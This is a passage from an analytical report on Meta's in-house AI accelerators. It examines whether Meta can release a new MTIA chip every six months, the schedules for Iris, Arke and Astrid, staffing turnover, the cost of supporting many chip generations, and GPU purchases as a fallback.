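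Song's argument is also much stronger for Nvidia's standard GPUs than for the reduced-memory AMD version, which reportedly suits language models poorly. If Meta uses that version for the first gigawatt of the AMD deal, it will gain another supplier but little extra freedom to change what its chips do.

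## Whether Meta can deliver a new chip every six months

Meta gains little from lower costs and an extra source of supply if its chips arrive late. In its March technical post, Meta said it could now release a chip "roughly every six months". Paul and colleagues report that the plan runs through 2027 and that other companies usually take a year or more between AI chips. Meta has kept fairly close to its schedule but has not yet shown that it can put two new generations into large-scale use within a year.

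### From first design to mass deployment

Song told Bloomberg that Meta's team typically needs two years to go from design to production. The usual steps are these:

1. Engineers forecast which models the company will run and choose the chip's memory, arithmetic and network speeds to suit them.
2. They write the detailed design, test it in simulation and lay out the circuits.
3. They send the finished layout to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. Changing the chip after this is slow and expensive.
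4. The manufacturer makes a few samples, and the engineers run real models on them to look for faults.
5. The company installs a small number of chips in its data centres while the manufacturer increases production.
6. Mass deployment begins.

Sohail, in *Meta Has Kicked Off Minor Deployment Of Its In-House AI Chip*, reported in 2025 that Meta was starting with a small deployment of its first training chip after a successful first tape-out. The chip was probably the MTIA 300, which was in production by March 2026.

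Faults in the samples can badly disrupt a schedule. 李 writes in *报道：Meta自研AI芯片“Iris”计划9月量产，2027年算力拟翻倍至14吉瓦* that testing samples usually takes months and that a major fault can force a redesign and a second tape-out. Engineers can often work around smaller faults in software.

Even a chip that works as designed may not suit the models Meta is running by the time it is ready. If Arke took the usual two years, Meta's engineers began designing it around early 2025, well before Muse launched in September 2026. An agent that keeps long histories for each user needs more memory than a simple chatbot, so a forecast based on chatbots could lead engineers to design a chip with plenty of computing power but too little memory. Song told Bloomberg in March that AI development had sped up so much in the previous two or three months that it had "blown everyone's minds". 杨 reports that Meta Superintelligence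 Labs, which develops the company's language models, now tells the chip team what its future models will need so that the team can forecast better.

### Overlapping designs

Meta still needs about two years for each chip. It can release one every six months because, as Song told Bloomberg, its teams build the new chips in parallel. If each takes two years and a new one starts every six months, four are in progress at any time.

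Releasing a new chip every six months shortens the wait for new features. Suppose engineers can add a feature to a chip until 12 months before its deployment. The feature would then reach data centres 12 to 18 months after they think of it. With a new chip every two years, it could take as long as 36 months.

Meta also reduces the work on each chip by reusing chiplets and racks, and says it can upgrade a single chiplet in months instead of years. Some steps between generations are also modest. The MTIA 450, for example, is closer to an upgrade of the 400 than to a new chip, which makes a six-month interval more believable.

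TechInsights' *Server Architecture Trends* (2026) describes the plan as a bet on chiplets, disciplined increases in power and stable workloads. The bet on stable workloads seems to conflict with Song's view that workloads change very quickly. Both can be right, because Meta can adjust number formats or add circuits for particular operations every six months but has fixed the rack and network for three generations. Meta would find it harder to accommodate a new kind of model that needs much faster links between chips.

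Because the designs overlap, Meta also learns some things about one chip too late to change the next. Meta says each generation builds on the one before, but it expected to finish designing Astrid in about October 2026, months before Arke enters its data centres. The Astrid team could learn from tests on Arke's first samples, but not from months of running thousands of the chips. Meta discovered how often the MTIA 200's memory failed only through that kind of use. If it found a similar problem in Arke next summer, Astrid might well have it too.

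### Meta's record since 2021

Meta's first AI chip was slow to appear. According to SemiAnalysis, markings on the MTIA 100 show that the packaging company Amkor assembled it in August 2021, but Meta did not present the chip publicly until May 2023. By then Nvidia was selling newer GPUs that did more work per watt on most workloads.

In 2022 Meta cancelled the rollout of an in-house chip that had missed internal targets. Rijo, citing Reuters, reports that Meta ordered Nvidia GPUs instead and redesigned several data centres to suit them. The chip's failure therefore led to extra data-centre work, on top of the money Meta had spent on the design.

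Meta did much better with the MTIA 200, which it had in production in 16 data centre regions less than nine months after receiving the first samples. This is the best evidence that Meta can move quickly once it has a working chip. It does not show that Meta can deliver a new chip every six months, because about two years passed between Meta's presentation of the MTIA 200 in April 2024 and its March 2026 announcement that the MTIA 300 was in production.

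#### FuriosaAI and Rivos

Bloomberg reported that Mark Zuckerberg had grown impatient with this progress by 2025. Meta offered $800 million for the South Korean chip start-up FuriosaAI, which rejected the offer. Meta then bought Rivos and took on more than 400 of its employees. Bloomberg credits the extra staff with helping Meta pursue several chip projects at once, which a six-month schedule requires.

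Ma and colleagues, who are much more critical, report that Meta wanted only the Rivos team that worked on accelerators and GPUs, but the founders insisted on selling the whole company. After the purchase, Meta made heavy cuts to the parts it did not want, and its existing managers divided many of the remaining engineers among their own projects. Rivos co-founder Mark Hayter has left, and several former Rivos employees joined another start-up, Nuvacore, after receiving their first block of Meta shares in May. Some of Meta's longer-serving chip engineers have also left, for companies including Arm and Nvidia.

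Departures matter because engineers who know a design well can find its faults faster. Ma and colleagues write that Meta reviews its staff every six months and cuts the lowest-rated 10–15% each time. A two-year chip project spans four reviews. If the same rates applied to the chip team, only 52–66% of the engineers who started a design would remain at the end, even if nobody else left. Ma and colleagues also write that plans change so often that six months of work can become pointless.

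Their account relies partly on former employees, and this year's test results suggest that the teams are working better than it implies. But Meta began the tested designs before most of the 2026 departures, so any damage from the departures would be more likely to show up in the chips due in 2028.

### The March schedule and progress since

| Chip | Plan in March 2026 | Position in early December 2026 | Compared with the plan |
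|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Already in production | Training R&R models | On schedule |
| MTIA 400 (Iris) | Deployment in preparation, no exact date | Production planned from September, start unconfirmed | Unclear |
| MTIA 450 (Arke) | Mass deployment in early 2027 | Samples work, deployment due in the first half of 2027 | On time or a few months late |
| MTIA 500 (Astrid) | About six months after the MTIA 450 | Design due for completion in about October, deployment due by the end of 2027 | Probably a few months later |

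#### Which chip was due to enter production in September

The chip in the July Reuters report was the MTIA 400. The report used only its code name, Iris, which Bloomberg had matched to the MTIA 400 in March. According to Meta's internal memo, manufacturing would start in September, and testing had taken only six weeks and found no major problems.

It isn't clear whether production began on time. Meta declined to comment on the July report, and there seems to have been no public confirmation by early December. Some press reports took the memo to mean that the chips would be in Meta's data centres by September, but Paul and colleagues mention only the start of manufacturing.

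Production did not quickly follow the short test. Meta said on 11 March that it had finished testing the MTIA 400 in its labs, so a September start to production would come about six months later. Meta has not explained the gap. Software, memory supplies and racks also have to be ready before a company can use a new chip in large numbers.

Manufacturing, packaging and rack assembly also take time, so chips that TSMC started in September might not enter service until around the end of the year. The MTIA 400 would then have only a few months in use before Arke arrives with twice the memory bandwidth, so Meta might reasonably order fewer MTIA 400s and save its memory and rack space for Arke.

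#### Arke and Astrid

Arke's schedule has barely changed in more than a year. In 2025 Wccftech relayed a report that mass production would begin in the first half of 2027, and Meta now expects to start using the chip in its data centres during the same period.

The first Arke samples arrived on 1 September 2026. If Arke takes nine months to go from first samples to wide deployment, as the MTIA 200 did, it will get there around the beginning of June 2027. Deployment in the first half of 2027 is therefore realistic, but mass deployment in early 2027, as Meta planned in March, would require the company to work considerably faster than it did on the MTIA 200.

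Arke is also harder to deploy than the smaller, simpler MTIA 200, though Meta will already have tested its rack design with the MTIA 400. Because the Arke samples performed almost exactly as simulated, a second tape-out looks unlikely. TSMC is already increasing production while Meta's engineers are still debugging, which could save months.

Astrid's schedule has less room for delay. Song had promised Arke for early 2027 and in March expected Astrid six months later, around the middle of the year. By September, Astrid's date was the end of 2027. Part of the difference may come from comparing first use with mass deployment, and the later date would still meet Meta's published promise, which was only for "2027".

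Meta has not announced whether it finished Astrid's design in October. If it did, and TSMC needs four months to produce the first samples, they would arrive in February 2027. Another nine months would take Meta to November. A fault that required a second tape-out would almost certainly delay Astrid into 2028.

If both chips arrive as now planned, they will be 6 to 12 months apart, depending on when in the first half Arke appears. That would still be faster than Meta has managed before. Meta has given no comparable schedule for later chips, though Song expects to keep producing chips that can compete with vendors' products over the next few years. 杨 reports that optical fibre technology could further improve their performance.

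### Keeping old chips for five years

Chips can work for more than five years, so a new one does not immediately replace the one before it. If Meta released a chip every six months and kept each for five years, it would eventually have 10 generations in service at once, compared with five if it released one a year.

The MTIA 200, 300, 400, 450 and 500 should all be in service by the end of 2027. Meta also uses or has ordered several generations of Nvidia and AMD GPUs, along with Google's TPUs, so it will probably have to support more than a dozen kinds of accelerator.

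#### The cost of supporting more generations

Each new chip needs its own kernels, so releasing two chips a year instead of one doubles the work of writing them. Meta can avoid much of this work because its kernel-writing systems are largely automatic and the MTIA generations have similar processing elements.

But a kernel that is fast on one MTIA chip may be slow on the next, as happened with one of KernelEvolve's kernels. Meta therefore has to test its most important kernels on every generation and choose among several versions.

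Each generation of chips also needs software updates. At the MTIA 200's rate of 23 low-level updates a year, five generations would need 115 a year, although some chips may share code. Meta also has to keep spare parts for each generation, but the MTIA 400, 450 and 500 share a chassis and racks, so technicians can use some of the same parts for all three.

#### Fewer chips for each design

More frequent releases also leave fewer chips to pay for each design. Bloomberg reports that taking a chip from design to manufacturing can cost billions of dollars. Suppose the cost is $2 billion, each chip saves Meta $5,000, and Meta installs 500,000 MTIA chips a year, or about 1 gigawatt:

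| Designs per year | Cost of each design | Gross saving per year | Left after design costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Two | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | A loss of $1.5 billion |
| Two, with reused parts | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

At this volume, Meta has to halve the cost of each design through reuse just to make two chips a year as profitable as one. The table leaves out the main benefit of the faster schedule, which is that Meta can install more efficient chips sooner. If new designs raised the saving per chip from $5,000 to $7,000, Meta would still save $1.5 billion after paying for two designs at $1 billion each. Higher volumes also help, and Meta plans to go well beyond 1 gigawatt.

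#### Retiring chips early

Meta could keep its fleet simpler by retiring chips sooner, but that would use up much of what it saves by building its own. In the earlier example, an $18,000 custom chip cost a total of $5,650 a year over five years. Retiring it after three years would raise the yearly share of the purchase price from $3,600 to $6,000 and the yearly total to $8,050, the same as the $30,000 GPU kept for five years.

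Retiring chips early makes more sense where electricity is scarce. An MTIA 500 has about twice as much memory bandwidth per watt as an MTIA 400, so replacing MTIA 400s with MTIA 500s could roughly double the text a data centre generates from the same power. The shared rack design makes the replacement easier, though each rack of MTIA 500s needs more power and cooling.

Meta can move older chips to less demanding work. The MTIA 400 can run ranking and recommendation (R&R) models as well as language models, so it could go on ranking posts after newer chips take over Muse. Its usefulness would then depend on how quickly R&R models grow. Arke will face the same uncertainty. If Meta began designing it in early 2025 and uses it until 2032, the first design decisions will affect its work for seven years. A faster release schedule improves only the chips Meta has yet to install.

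### What bought GPUs do if a chip is late

Buying GPUs lets Meta keep expanding while it waits for its own chips. According to Pakistan Today (2026), the July memo said Meta had added 1 gigawatt of computing capacity in the first half of 2026 and expected to add another 5.5 gigawatts by the end of the year. Most of that increase must come from purchased hardware, since Meta planned to start producing the MTIA 400 only in September. A delay to an MTIA chip would affect a much smaller part of Meta's plans, because Meta has committed to just over 1 gigawatt of MTIA chips for the 12 months from September.

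If Arke were six months late, Meta might need substitutes for about half a gigawatt of Arke chips. GPUs could do the work, but Meta would lose the expected saving, about $4.4 billion at the 40% price advantage Bank of America assumed. Meta could instead install more MTIA 400s in the same racks, but at equal power they would have only about 59% of Arke's memory bandwidth, so they would generate much less text.

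Meta is better prepared to switch to GPUs than it was in 2022, because it already runs many of its models on both GPUs and MTIA and has large GPU orders under way. But a building prepared for MTIA racks may need different power or cooling equipment before it can take Nvidia's or AMD's racks. AMD's reduced-memory GPU would also be a poor replacement for Arke.

Meta would also have to order the extra GPUs early. A serious fault in Arke might become clear only a few months before the planned deployment, and the HBM shortage could make it hard to get more GPUs by then. Meta would still have to pay for GPUs ordered in advance if Arke arrived on time, but it is short enough of capacity to use both.
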